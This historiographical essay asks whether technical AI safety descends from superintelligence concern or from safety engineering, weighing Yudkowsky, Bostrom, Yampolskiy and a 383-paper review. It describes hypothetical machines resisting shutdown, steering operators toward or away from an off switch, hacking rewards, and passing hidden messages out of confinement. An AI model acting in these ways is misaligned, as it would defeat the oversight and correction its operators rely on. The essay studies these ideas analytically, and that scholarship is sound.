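# Did technical AI safety begin in machine learning reliability and safety engineering?

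## The question of origins and how it can be tested

Technical AI safety is research on methods that keep AI systems from causing unintended harm. It differs from AI policy and AI law, which concern the rules people and companies must follow. Its problems range from image classifiers that fail in fog to controlling machines more intelligent than any person. Its researchers disagree about where the field came from. Some trace it to a small circle of writers who feared superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Others trace it to engineers and computer scientists who had long been making machines dependable for ordinary reasons.

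Two researchers who both say they work on AI safety may study very different problems. One works for an aircraft manufacturer, on a flight controller containing a neural network, a program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Before the regulator lets it fly, she must show that it will not push the aircraft into a state from which it cannot recover. The other works at a research institute and studies whether a superintelligent system, which nobody has yet built, would let its operators correct it or switch it off. Accident investigators have long files on the kind of failure she fears but none on the kind he does. Yet both researchers might read the same paper on how a learned controller behaves when its inputs are unlike anything in its training data. Did one of their subjects grow out of the other, or did they begin separately?

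The term "AI safety" is too broad to settle where the field began. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it to include robustness to changed data, safe exploration, alignment and threats to human existence, which covers both researchers who work on reliability and those who worry about superintelligence. People who build aircraft and weapons use "safety" more narrowly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and argues that definitions in the AI debate seldom overlap with the meaning in safety-critical fields and may contradict it. Under the standard's definition, a flight controller can be certified as safe only for a stated use, once its makers have reduced the remaining risk as far as is practicable. Researchers who worry about superintelligence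 have no comparable threshold, because no society has agreed how much of that risk it will tolerate.

### Machine learning and safety terms

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets them. Suppose the engineer wants a model that uses the aircraft's other sensors to estimate the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. She collects a hundred thousand recordings from those sensors, each labeled with the true angle. The training program runs the model on the recordings, squares the error of each estimate, averages the squares, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the average. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a trained model.

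The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, here the average squared error. It approximates what the engineer wants, but never exactly. An average over all recordings gives a two-degree error in calm cruise the same weight as a two-degree error just before touchdown, though only the second is likely to be fatal.

Her recordings also come from particular flights, with a particular mix of airports, seasons and loads. Statisticians treat them as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. If the model does well on new recordings from the same distribution, we have good evidence that it will do well on similar flights, but only weak evidence that it will do well in an Arctic winter if all the data came from summer. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Robustness is the ability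 to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those expected.

Engineers have used control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, to build aircraft with an extremely low chance of failure that they can validate before flight. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this with modern machine learning and observes that the latter offers no similar guarantees. There is always a chance that a learned system will meet a situation nobody foresaw and fail.

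Some models act as well as estimate. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward, over and over. Its policy is the rule by which it picks, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected total of future rewards as large as possible:

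r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This set-up creates two problems. First, the agent learns which actions are bad partly by taking them, which does no harm in a simulator but could cause an expensive crash in a real helicopter. Learning without serious or irreversible damage is the problem of safe exploration. Second, only the reward counts in training, so a delivery drone that earns reward for speed and loses none for near misses will learn to fly close past people if that route is shorter. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way the designer did not want.

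The safety vocabulary is older. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm in unlucky circumstances, such as a controller that keeps using readings from an airspeed sensor after ice has blocked it. An accident is the unintended event in which the harm happens. An aircraft can have a hazard for twenty years without an accident, so engineers look for hazards before accidents happen. Safety engineering is the discipline of finding hazards and designing systems to keep them from leading to accidents. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists its usual activities as identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to lower the total risk.

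Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The researcher at the institute fears an alignment failure in a system capable enough to cause either outcome.

His worry is easy to restate in her terms. A badly chosen reward is a hazard, and a superintelligence acting on it would be an accident. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that one can read research on faulty rewards as hazard identification. Restating ideas this way is useful in research, but it can mislead a historian because it makes almost any two pieces of work look related.

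### Three accounts of the beginning

On the single-origin view, the field of AI safety began with concern about superintelligence, and the people who had that concern later adopted the vocabulary of machine learning.

On the engineering view, AI safety continues the established practice of making technology safe and reliable. Concern about human extinction is then a later addition, or one branch among many.

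On the merger view, different groups started separate lines of work for their own reasons, and the present field formed when those lines merged around 2015 and 2016.

These are claims about the past, and they are easy to confuse with claims about what AI safety is or ought to be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare several concepts of AI safety. It could include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, only research on catastrophes from future systems, or only research that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. They ask which concept would be best to have and choose the broadest. These definitions don't establish when the field began or what it developed from. Someone could hold, for example, that AI safety ought to be a branch of safety engineering because it did not start as one and is weaker as a result.

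Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) claim in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the field has "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices", and they support this with a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They mapped which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts and found four clusters. They say the cluster on safe reinforcement learning mirrors the principles of control theory, and the one on supervised learning (training on examples with known answers, as with the wing-angle model) reflects the concerns of reliability engineering.

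The similarity in subject matter is real, but a map of the words papers use does not show who read whom. The sample is also skewed toward peer-reviewed work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed literature for terms such as "safe" and "robust", then added papers by following citations from eleven influential ones. They acknowledge leaving out the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which are central places of discussion for some AI safety communities. Such a sample can establish that a large engineering literature exists, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the field descends from it.

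### Four tests of a claim about origins

The simplest test of origins is who had the problem first. Publication dates mostly settle this, provided that one defines the problem before looking for the earliest case, because looser definitions admit older cases. Defined loosely, as a servant doing what it was told and not what its master wanted, the problem appears in folk tales; defined narrowly, as a policy exploiting an error in a learned reward, it cannot be older than learned rewards. A claim of priority that depends on the loose definition is weak.

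Two groups are independent if each came to the problem without the other. The evidence for this is mostly a lack of connections, such as groups that don't cite each other, hold separate conferences, and state motives that have nothing in common. This evidence can mislead, because two groups that never cite each other may have learned from the same textbook. In that case they agree because they share a source, and neither group got its ideas from the other.

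Influence requires that later work used the earlier work, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. As the historian Skinner (1966) explained in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, a historian who calls one idea an influence on another must show a connection close enough to rule out chance, while admitting that it falls short of strict causation. Even a direct statement by the person influenced is weak evidence, because people have reasons to name a grander source than their real one or to hide an embarrassing one. Both motives are plausible here. A researcher who wanted a hearing at a machine learning conference had reason to cite work on robustness, and one who wanted money from donors worried about extinction had reason to cite the literature on superintelligence.

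Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, concluded that it is practically impossible to prove intellectual influence. That is probably right if proof means ruling out every other way the later author could have reached the idea. But that standard is too strict for a technical field, and most histories of science would fail it. Engineers leave clearer evidence of influence than philosophers do. A paper that takes over an earlier algorithm, keeps its notation and runs its benchmark has used the earlier work, even if its authors later remember otherwise. A citation in a list of related work is weaker evidence, because authors add such citations out of courtesy or at a reviewer's request, and resemblance alone is the weakest.

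Continuity concerns whether the same researchers carried on, whether the same funders paid them, and whether they published and met in the same places. One field can influence another without it. For example, a student may take a theorem from a library book and never meet anyone from the field that produced it. Continuity can also occur when no ideas pass between fields, as when a laboratory goes on with last year's robustness research but calls it AI safety because a new grant programme uses that term.

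The four tests may give different results, and there is no reason to expect a single answer for the whole field. For example, research on robustness to changed data could have a different history from research on alignment.

### Precursors and roots

An invented case shows how the tests can give different results. In 1994, a doctoral student in aeronautics works out how a helicopter controller can learn from experience without ever leaving a set of states from which it can recover. Nobody cites her thesis. In 2015, a young mathematician who fears superintelligence asks how a powerful agent might learn about the world without doing anything irreversible, and derives the same method. The thesis has priority by twenty-one years, but it has no influence on the mathematician's paper, which would be the same if the thesis had been lost. The two worked independently, and no person, grant or conference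 connects them.

The thesis is a precursor, meaning earlier work that resembles later work. A root is earlier work that the later work grew from, so that without it the later work would have been different, or would have come later or not at all. If the mathematician had been given the problem by his supervisor, who had examined the thesis in 1994, the thesis would be a root, even though the dates and equations would be the same.

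Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit farmer, stated the principle of natural selection in 1831, in the appendix to a book on growing timber for warships. After *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, he claimed the idea in print. Charles Darwin conceded that Matthew had anticipated him by many years, but said that neither he nor, apparently, any other naturalist had heard of Matthew's views. Darwin's word alone would not settle whether Matthew influenced him, for the reason Skinner gives. But in a private letter of April 1860, Darwin told the geologist Charles Lyell that he had just ordered the book, and no direct evidence has turned up that he had read it before. Matthew published the principle before Darwin, but on this evidence modern biology would have taken the same course without him.

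Historians of science have long distrusted the idea of a precursor. Hélène Metzger attacked it in a 1939 lecture in Paris, which *Hélène Metzger on Precursors* (2021) presents in English. *Reflections on the concept of 'precursor'* (2010) uses the case of Juan de Vilanova, whom many celebrate as the first scientist to accept that palaeolithic cave paintings were prehistoric, to show how historians have created precursors after the fact. The usual error is to take a present-day category and apply it to earlier people who seem to fit. *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) gives a rule against this: historians should not describe a person as doing something in terms that the person could not have understood. A control theorist who proved in 1985 that a system would stay within its limits was proving stability. It is misleading to say that he was doing early AI safety, and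 worse to say that he failed to see its importance.

Under the rule, we can still ask whether people in AI safety later picked up his theorem, and the three views imply different answers. If the single-origin view is correct, engineering work should often have come first but had less influence, with the founders of the field borrowing from it only after they had their own agenda. Supporting the engineering view takes more than early dates. It also requires evidence that later safety researchers used the older methods or came out of the older institutions. If the merger view is correct, the two groups should have worked independently until about 2015 and borrowed from each other afterwards. A well-documented case of borrowing in 2005 would count against this view, as would evidence that the groups shared little more than a name in the decade after 2016.

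## The view that AI safety began with concern about superintelligence

People who hold the single-origin view argue that the founders of AI safety were concerned about superintelligence long before they had a machine on which to study the problem. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, divide the field's history into three periods: speculation up to about 2000, formal reasoning about superintelligent agents up to 2014, and a larger, more experimental discipline since then. In their words, an academic discipline "has coalesced from nascent concerns about 'ultraintelligence' and the 'singularity'". In Transformer's similar account, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research grew from the work of one writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and academics later brought it into machine learning.

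### From friendly AI to an organised field

This line of thought starts with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design an improved successor, the successor could do the same, and the machines would soon be far more intelligent than people. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

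Yudkowsky turned Good's proviso into a subject of research. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to build advanced AI safely. Its goal was what he called Friendly AI, a system whose actions are on the whole benevolent and good for humanity. In his 2001 design, the system's main aim is to become friendlier, and it revises its idea of friendliness as it gains experience. In 2004 he proposed that such a system should act on what humanity would want if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those wishes agree. He did not specify how much agreement would be needed. At some point the institute stopped trying to bring about advanced AI and turned to making it safe, though Burden and his co-authors cannot date the change. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

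In 2008 Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that almost any goal would give a capable system the same intermediate aims. A system cannot pursue its goal if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because it would then stop pursuing the present one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, called this tendency instrumental convergence. He added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. If both are right, greater intelligence will not by itself make a machine kind, and even a machine with no ill will towards people may compete with them for resources.

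In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into a factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not solve the problem, because the machine can never be quite certain that it counted correctly and can always use more resources to count again.

Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI found a similar difficulty with an off switch, and a small calculation shows how it arises. Suppose a machine expects a value of 5 from carrying on with its task. If shutdown is worth less than 5 to it, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If shutdown is worth more, it has a reason to make them press it. A value of exactly 5 looks neutral, but it makes gambling attractive. Take a plan that yields 10 half the time and 0 the other half. On average it yields 5, no better than the safe course. But a machine that can force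 a shutdown after a bad result gets 5 where it would have got 0, so the gamble is now worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5

The problem of AI systems making plans about whether they will be switched off is probably the best evidence for the single-origin view. It is hard to see how this problem could have come out of reliability engineering, since an ordinary flight controller makes no such plans. Burden and colleagues point out that the people who worked on these questions in the 2000s took their tools from decision theory and Bayesian statistics.

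Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* collected these arguments in 2014 and drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden and colleagues cautiously suggest that this publicity and the rapid progress of machine learning both contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. There is good evidence of continuity, since the same institutes carried on through the period and the later writers openly built on the earlier ones.

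The chapter is a history of what it calls AI existential safety, the prevention of harms as grave as human extinction. Any history of that subject would begin with people who wrote about extinction. The chapter is good evidence about those people and their successors, but it can't settle whether research on robustness or safe exploration began the same way.

### How the name came into use

The history of the name also supports this view, though it shows that the founders looked to engineering quite early. In a 2011 conference paper, published in print as Yampolskiy (2013), *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering". He presented only that full phrase as new. Elsewhere in the paper he writes of "AI safety research" as if his readers already knew the term, so he was probably not the first to use it.

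He criticized machine ethics, the attempt to give machines moral judgment. He complained that most papers on it only argued about which moral code to install. He wanted superintelligent machines to be safe by design. One proposal was to confine such a machine and ask it only "safe questions", whose answers people could have found without it. For example, a scientist with two equally promising possible cures for cancer, each of which will take three years to test, could ask the machine which to try first. The answer fits in a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a bad answer would at worst cause a three-year delay.

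A safety engineer would find the paper's title more familiar than its contents. Yampolskiy does not list hazards, estimate how likely each one is, or set an acceptable level of risk. He treats confinement as a computer security problem, in which the machine must not pass information out through covert channels. These are routes that nobody intended for communication, and security researchers had studied them for decades. His "grand challenge" for the new field was a machine that redesigns itself thousands of times and can prove at each step that it is still safe.

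Yampolskiy, who named the field, wrote that some concrete technical work had already begun. He cited three papers by Diana Gordon (later Gordon-Spears) on keeping learning agents within bounds, one of which she had presented at a leading machine learning conference in 1998. So a machine learning researcher had worked on at least part of the problem before he did. But he took no method from her papers, and a citation of this kind is weak evidence of influence.

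Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) expanded the paper into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, as people do. Joshua Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which also circulated the article under its own name. The title kept the word "engineering", but the argument moved closer to Yudkowsky's. In the first version, Yampolskiy had quoted with approval the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it enough for robots to respect the law. In the new version, he and Fox rejected Hanson's reasoning for superintelligent machines, because a machine far stronger than any state need not fear punishment. They also rejected outside constraints as a lasting solution, since a cleverer machine could get round them. Instead, they wrote, "the AI must want to cooperate", which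 was also the aim of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI.

Yampolskiy, who did most to attach the word "engineering" to this field, did not expect engineering to work on the machines that worried him most. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, he compared safety engineering to product design, in which the maker worries about liability and tests whether the system follows its specification. Muehlhauser doubted that this would be enough for fully autonomous machines with general intelligence, and Yampolskiy agreed. He believed that nothing could make such machines safe and that nobody should build them, and he called safety engineering "the best we can do".

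### Krueger's account of 2015

David Krueger was a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute and describes himself as a long-time member of the community concerned about existential risk. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), he writes that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 "in what I view as an effort to legitimize" work on existential risk. He says they did this by broadening the subject to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others that set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems.

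This is one person's testimony about motive, given about eleven years later, and Krueger marks it as his own view. Yampolskiy was using the term in 2011, so what happened around 2015 can only have been its wider adoption, perhaps with a wider meaning. Krueger offers some support for the wider meaning by quoting his own 2021 doctoral thesis, where he wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI. If insiders still used it in that narrow sense, the broad sense was an addition. He also recalls that Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. That is evidence that the meaning widened, but not of why anyone widened it.

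Other people in the same community also thought about which words would persuade. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the phrase "AI accident". It traces the phrase to a remark by the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2012, with some sign of earlier use on LessWrong in 2010, and credits *Concrete Problems* with the first definition of accidents in machine learning systems. A commenter objected to choosing appealing language over precise language, warning that researchers might support preventing accidents because they were thinking of self-driving cars, while the people asking for their support had long-term AGI in mind. The exchange makes Krueger's account more plausible, but it concerns a different word and took place after *Concrete Problems* was published, so it cannot confirm what anyone intended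 in 2015.

There is also a more innocent explanation. *Concrete Problems* may have taken a broad subject because its authors believed that a cleaning robot and a superintelligence could fail for related reasons, and wanted to study that shared problem. Several of them had ties to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on risks from advanced AI, but that fits either explanation. They could also have believed in the shared problem and still wanted a respectable hearing.

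Krueger describes a term for existential risk that grew to include car crashes. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe a shift in the opposite direction. They start from the meaning of "safety" in safety science and argue that, when people apply the word to AI, it has stretched to cover existential risks and systemic injustice. The two accounts can both be true because they concern different terms. Engineers used "safety" long before anyone worried about AI. People who feared superintelligence were using "AI safety" by 2011, and its meaning later spread to ordinary failures. This history makes it hard to infer the field's origins from its name.

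By the end of the 2010s, academics commonly used "AI safety" in its broad sense. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a workshop paper, defines AI safety as concerned with "all possible dangers and harmful effects" of AI, and lists both Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems* among the landmarks of the field. In 2024 Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, told Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that people should name their particular concerns more precisely. If the broadening was a strategy to help people working on existential risk, it succeeded, but the broad meaning became a nuisance to some of them.

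### Critics who accept the genealogy

Some of the field's critics give much the same account of its origins. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call three sets of ideas "foundational" to the field: the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now). They argue that the communities interested in these ideas, which began to form in the early 2000s, have merged into one, with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. As evidence, they examine the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, prize competitions and funding, including the large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

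Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further back. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs that starts with transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to enhance themselves, and ends with longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page that introduces their paper, they want to explain how building AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They trace the values behind that goal to the eugenics movement, using a history of ideas as evidence. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, given how loosely the beliefs it covers are connected.

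The critics' agreement with sympathetic writers is weaker evidence than such agreement usually is, because neither group of critics set out to test the rival accounts. Ahmed and colleagues studied people whom these ideas had already drawn together, and deliberately left out parallel communities. Gebru and Torres mainly explain why companies want to build AGI. That subject overlaps with the history of safety research, since Yudkowsky's institute began with the aim of building advanced AI, but a laboratory's reasons for wanting AGI do not explain where robustness tests came from. A historian could accept everything Ahmed and colleagues found about forums and prizes and still think that engineers supplied most of the field's techniques.

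### Where the methods came from

In August 2014, shortly before the supposed merger, MIRI (2014) published a plan for AGI safety engineering that divided the work into two kinds of research. Verification-directed research would extend existing tools for checking that a system meets its specification. Requirements-directed research would study what the specification should contain and test the answers on simple mathematical models.

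The verification part relies heavily on existing engineering. It recommends better software for model checking, which searches a system's possible states for rule violations. It also recommends a method by Gordon, by then publishing as Spears, for rechecking an agent after it has learned something new, without starting the proof from scratch. It cites the computer scientist John Rushby on safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. MIRI's staff plainly knew of earlier work on assurance and thought it worth continuing.

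MIRI chose a different approach, which it described as "mostly requirements-directed". It gave priority to new lines of research over building on current verification methods, partly because fewer people were working on the relevant mathematics. The plan is therefore early and clear evidence that people worried about superintelligence were reading the engineers' work, but it also states explicitly that their own main work was different.

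An example of that work is the so-called Löbian obstacle. Suppose a machine may install a successor only after proving that the successor will act safely. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the machine must show that whatever the successor proves is true. Let both reason from the same set of axioms, T. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that for any claim P,

if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

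If T could prove in general that everything it proves is true, then by the theorem it would prove every claim, including false ones. A consistent T therefore cannot prove this about itself, and the machine can fully trust only a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. After enough generations, the remaining axioms may be too weak to prove much. This problem follows directly from the worry about self-improving machines, and the tools used to study it came from logic. Neither the problem nor the tools draw much on aviation safety or tests of image classifiers.

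The view seems to fit ordinary machine learning reliability less well. Yampolskiy and Fox, citing Yudkowsky, warned that an AI might behave dangerously in environments unlike any in its programming, training or testing. This warning describes the problem of distribution shift, and it could have given an engineer whose classifier failed in fog another reason to care about that problem, but it came with no measurement, algorithm or benchmark she could use.

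The post-2014 research that Burden and colleagues describe is mixed in the same way. One proposal, iterated amplification, breaks a task too hard for people to judge into parts they can judge, trains systems on those parts, and then trains another system to imitate the combined result. It is meant to supervise machines more capable than their supervisors, a goal that comes directly from the concern about superintelligence, but its training steps are machine learning. Burden and colleagues also describe *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds from 2017 that test for safe exploration and reward hacking, among other things. They say such tests should also help with self-driving cars. They do not trace safe exploration any further back.

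A defender of the single-origin view can reply that a field begins when people first ask its central question, whatever tools it later adopts. This reply seems right for alignment, because Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom asked the question and later researchers took it from them. It is much weaker for robustness and safe exploration, because control engineers may already have been asking how a machine could learn without wrecking itself.

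## The view that AI safety continues safety engineering

On the engineering view, AI is one more technology that people have had to learn to make safe. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, notes that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity each produced a specialised safety science, and she finds the same practices in all of them. Engineers build in redundancy so that one failure does not bring down the whole system, monitor the system continuously to catch and correct problems, and back technical standards with rules that change as evidence accumulates. She calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an outlier "rather than as the latest entrant in this lineage".

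The main evidence for this view is the review of 383 papers that she wrote with Balint Gyevnar, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published.

### What the review found

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, closing the search on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from the eleven seed papers added 117. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and kept about one paper in seven. They dropped any paper that was not mainly about AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or applied only to one narrow domain.

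They labeled each paper with the risks it addressed, building on a 2018 classification by the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The table lists the resulting eight types of risk from most to least common.

| Type of risk | What the papers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels in training data, corrupted inputs, freak data points |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can inspect, breaches of privacy |
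| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices |
| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | Damage or broken constraints during trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs altered to fool a model, poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Data that change over time |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction, rewrite themselves or tamper with their reward |

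Of the 383 papers, 110 (about 29 percent) were labelled as dealing with noise and outliers, and 20 (about 5 percent) with undesirable behaviour. Because a paper could have more than one label, there were 475 labels in total, of which these two groups made up 23.2 and 4.2 percent. The few papers that deal directly with existential risk are in the smallest group. According to Kasirzadeh, roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy.

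The review found two clusters of terms besides those on reinforcement learning and supervised learning. One, the largest of the four, concerns people and society and includes terms for trust, accountability and assurance. The other concerns adversarial attacks, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare to cybersecurity threats.

The review is strong evidence against the belief that published AI safety research is mostly about extinction. But its labels sort papers by subject rather than motive, so the 4.2 percent figure is not an estimate of how much of this research came from people worried about extinction. For example, research on whether training could produce a model with an objective of its own counts under "lack of control enforcement", although this is a standard worry among people who fear superintelligence. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who later wrote about catastrophic risks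 from AI, is the first author of both much-cited examples for noise and outliers. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, co-wrote one of the examples for unsafe exploration.

### From resemblance to roots

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh infer "historical roots" from these findings by matching each group of papers with an older discipline, such as control theory or reliability engineering. They also compare training agents in simulation to using flight simulators. They conclude that AI safety is an "organic evolution" of earlier research on technological safety.

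But resemblance alone does not show that one field grew out of another. If, as Kasirzadeh describes, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals each produced their own safety science, the fields may resemble each other because people reinvent much of that science each time.

The choice of search terms also strongly affected the result. In statistics, "robust" has long described methods that a few bad data points cannot spoil, so a search for the word in machine learning papers will naturally find many about noise and outliers. Some of these probably owe more to statisticians than to safety engineers or people worried about superintelligence. That would be evidence against the view that AI safety grew only out of concern about existential risk, but it would not show that the field began in safety engineering.

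The review's chart of publications per year also can't show a tradition that existed before the supposed merger, because it starts in 2015. The sample does include some older work, such as a 2004 paper on learning a task from an expert's demonstrations. But the growth that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report begins in 2016, and they attribute it partly to the spread of deep learning. *Concrete Problems* is one of their eleven seed papers, along with a paper by Yampolskiy and a proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other. The seeds added only 117 candidates, so they can't have changed the totals much. Still, the counts don't separate the papers in the sample that grew out of the 2016 agenda from those that developed independently of it.

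Reference lists would be a better test of whether AI safety grew out of safety engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded each paper's year, its authors' affiliations and how often others had cited it. If most of the 110 papers on noise and outliers cited reliability engineers, that would be good evidence for the engineering view, but the review does not report how many did.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's most useful historical remark is a brief one about research on safer ways to train agents. They say that earlier papers in this area were mainly a response to technical and computational difficulties in reinforcement learning, and that only recent ones deal explicitly with aligning an agent's rewards with human goals. If they are right, people worked on the problem for other reasons before alignment became a motive. But they give no counts by year to support this, and the early motive they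 describe came from machine learning itself, not from safety engineering.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review is a snapshot of a fast-moving field and leaves out most preprints, where AI safety research often appears first. They also acknowledge that their own labeling introduces some bias, but believe the effect is minimal with so many papers. I expect a large sample to cancel out random mistakes, but not a consistent bias that affects every label.

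In her 2025 article, Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that fixes for today's systems will not scale to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced incrementally, as when early aircraft inspections developed over decades into today's airworthiness rules, though she grants that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges". The second is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. She thinks such talk does harm once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust, and that visible benefits now could help sustain funding for long-term work. Both replies concern what people should do next, and someone who holds the single-origin view could accept them.

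### A definition borrowed from engineering

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) appeared in January, five months before *Concrete Problems*, and provides the kind of evidence that the review lacks. It took a definition of safety from earlier work, meant to cover every branch of engineering, and applied it to machine learning. On this definition, safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities, which more knowledge could in principle remove. An unwanted event counts as harm only if it is severe enough, so a blurry video stream is not a safety problem.

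The average error that training lowers is called the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here *h* is the model, *m* is the number of examples, and *L* is the penalty for predicting h(x) when the true answer is y. With enough examples, this average approaches the expected error on new cases from the same distribution. Varshney, who worked at IBM, pointed out that this addresses risk but not uncertainty. The examples may come from the wrong distribution. Even if they come from the right one, they may not include rare combinations of inputs, and the model's answers in those cases depend on assumptions built into the method. An average over millions of cases is also of little use to a doctor who will apply the model to only a handful of patients.

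He then took four general safety strategies that earlier writers had found across engineering and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, for example by not using hydrogen in an airship. For learned models, Varshney suggested excluding inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome and using models simple enough for people to spot quirks learned from the data.

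Safety reserves are spare capacity, such as a beam that can carry more than its intended load. In machine learning, the designer can prepare for the worst condition instead of the average one. Let θ stand for the unknown condition, R(h, θ) for the model's error in it, and R\*(θ) for the lowest error anyone could achieve if they knew θ. The designer then picks the model with the smallest value of

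max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

Suppose a model that estimates an aircraft's wing angle will be used in summer and winter, and the lowest achievable errors are 1 in summer and 4 in winter. Model A has errors of 1 in summer and 12 in winter, and model B has errors of 2 and 6. If 90% of the recordings come from summer, A has the lower average error, 2.1 against 2.4, so ordinary training favours A. But A's winter error is three times the lowest achievable, while B's error is at most twice the lowest achievable in either season, so B is better under the worst-case rule.

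A system that fails safely does no harm when it stops working, like a train that brakes if the driver lets go of a switch. A model can do something similar by passing doubtful cases to a person. Designers often treat a case as doubtful when it is close to the boundary between two categories. Varshney warned that this works badly where there are no training examples, because the boundary's position there is mostly a guess. He would send every case with a rare combination of features to a person.

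The last strategy, procedural safeguards, covers measures outside the core system, such as audits and warnings. His examples for machine learning were software that guides non-specialists through setting up a model, and open code and data that the public can examine.

Varshney did borrow from safety engineering, with citations, and the borrowing did not depend on any worry about superintelligence. He mentioned that machines might surpass human intelligence only to say that they would need safe design either way. But the borrowing is weak evidence of continuity. He described machine learning as a domain without existing safety principles, and he knew of no earlier work that had analysed it with a precise definition of this kind. Some of the techniques he listed, such as declining to answer in doubtful cases, were already in use in machine learning, and only the category he put them in came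 from engineering.

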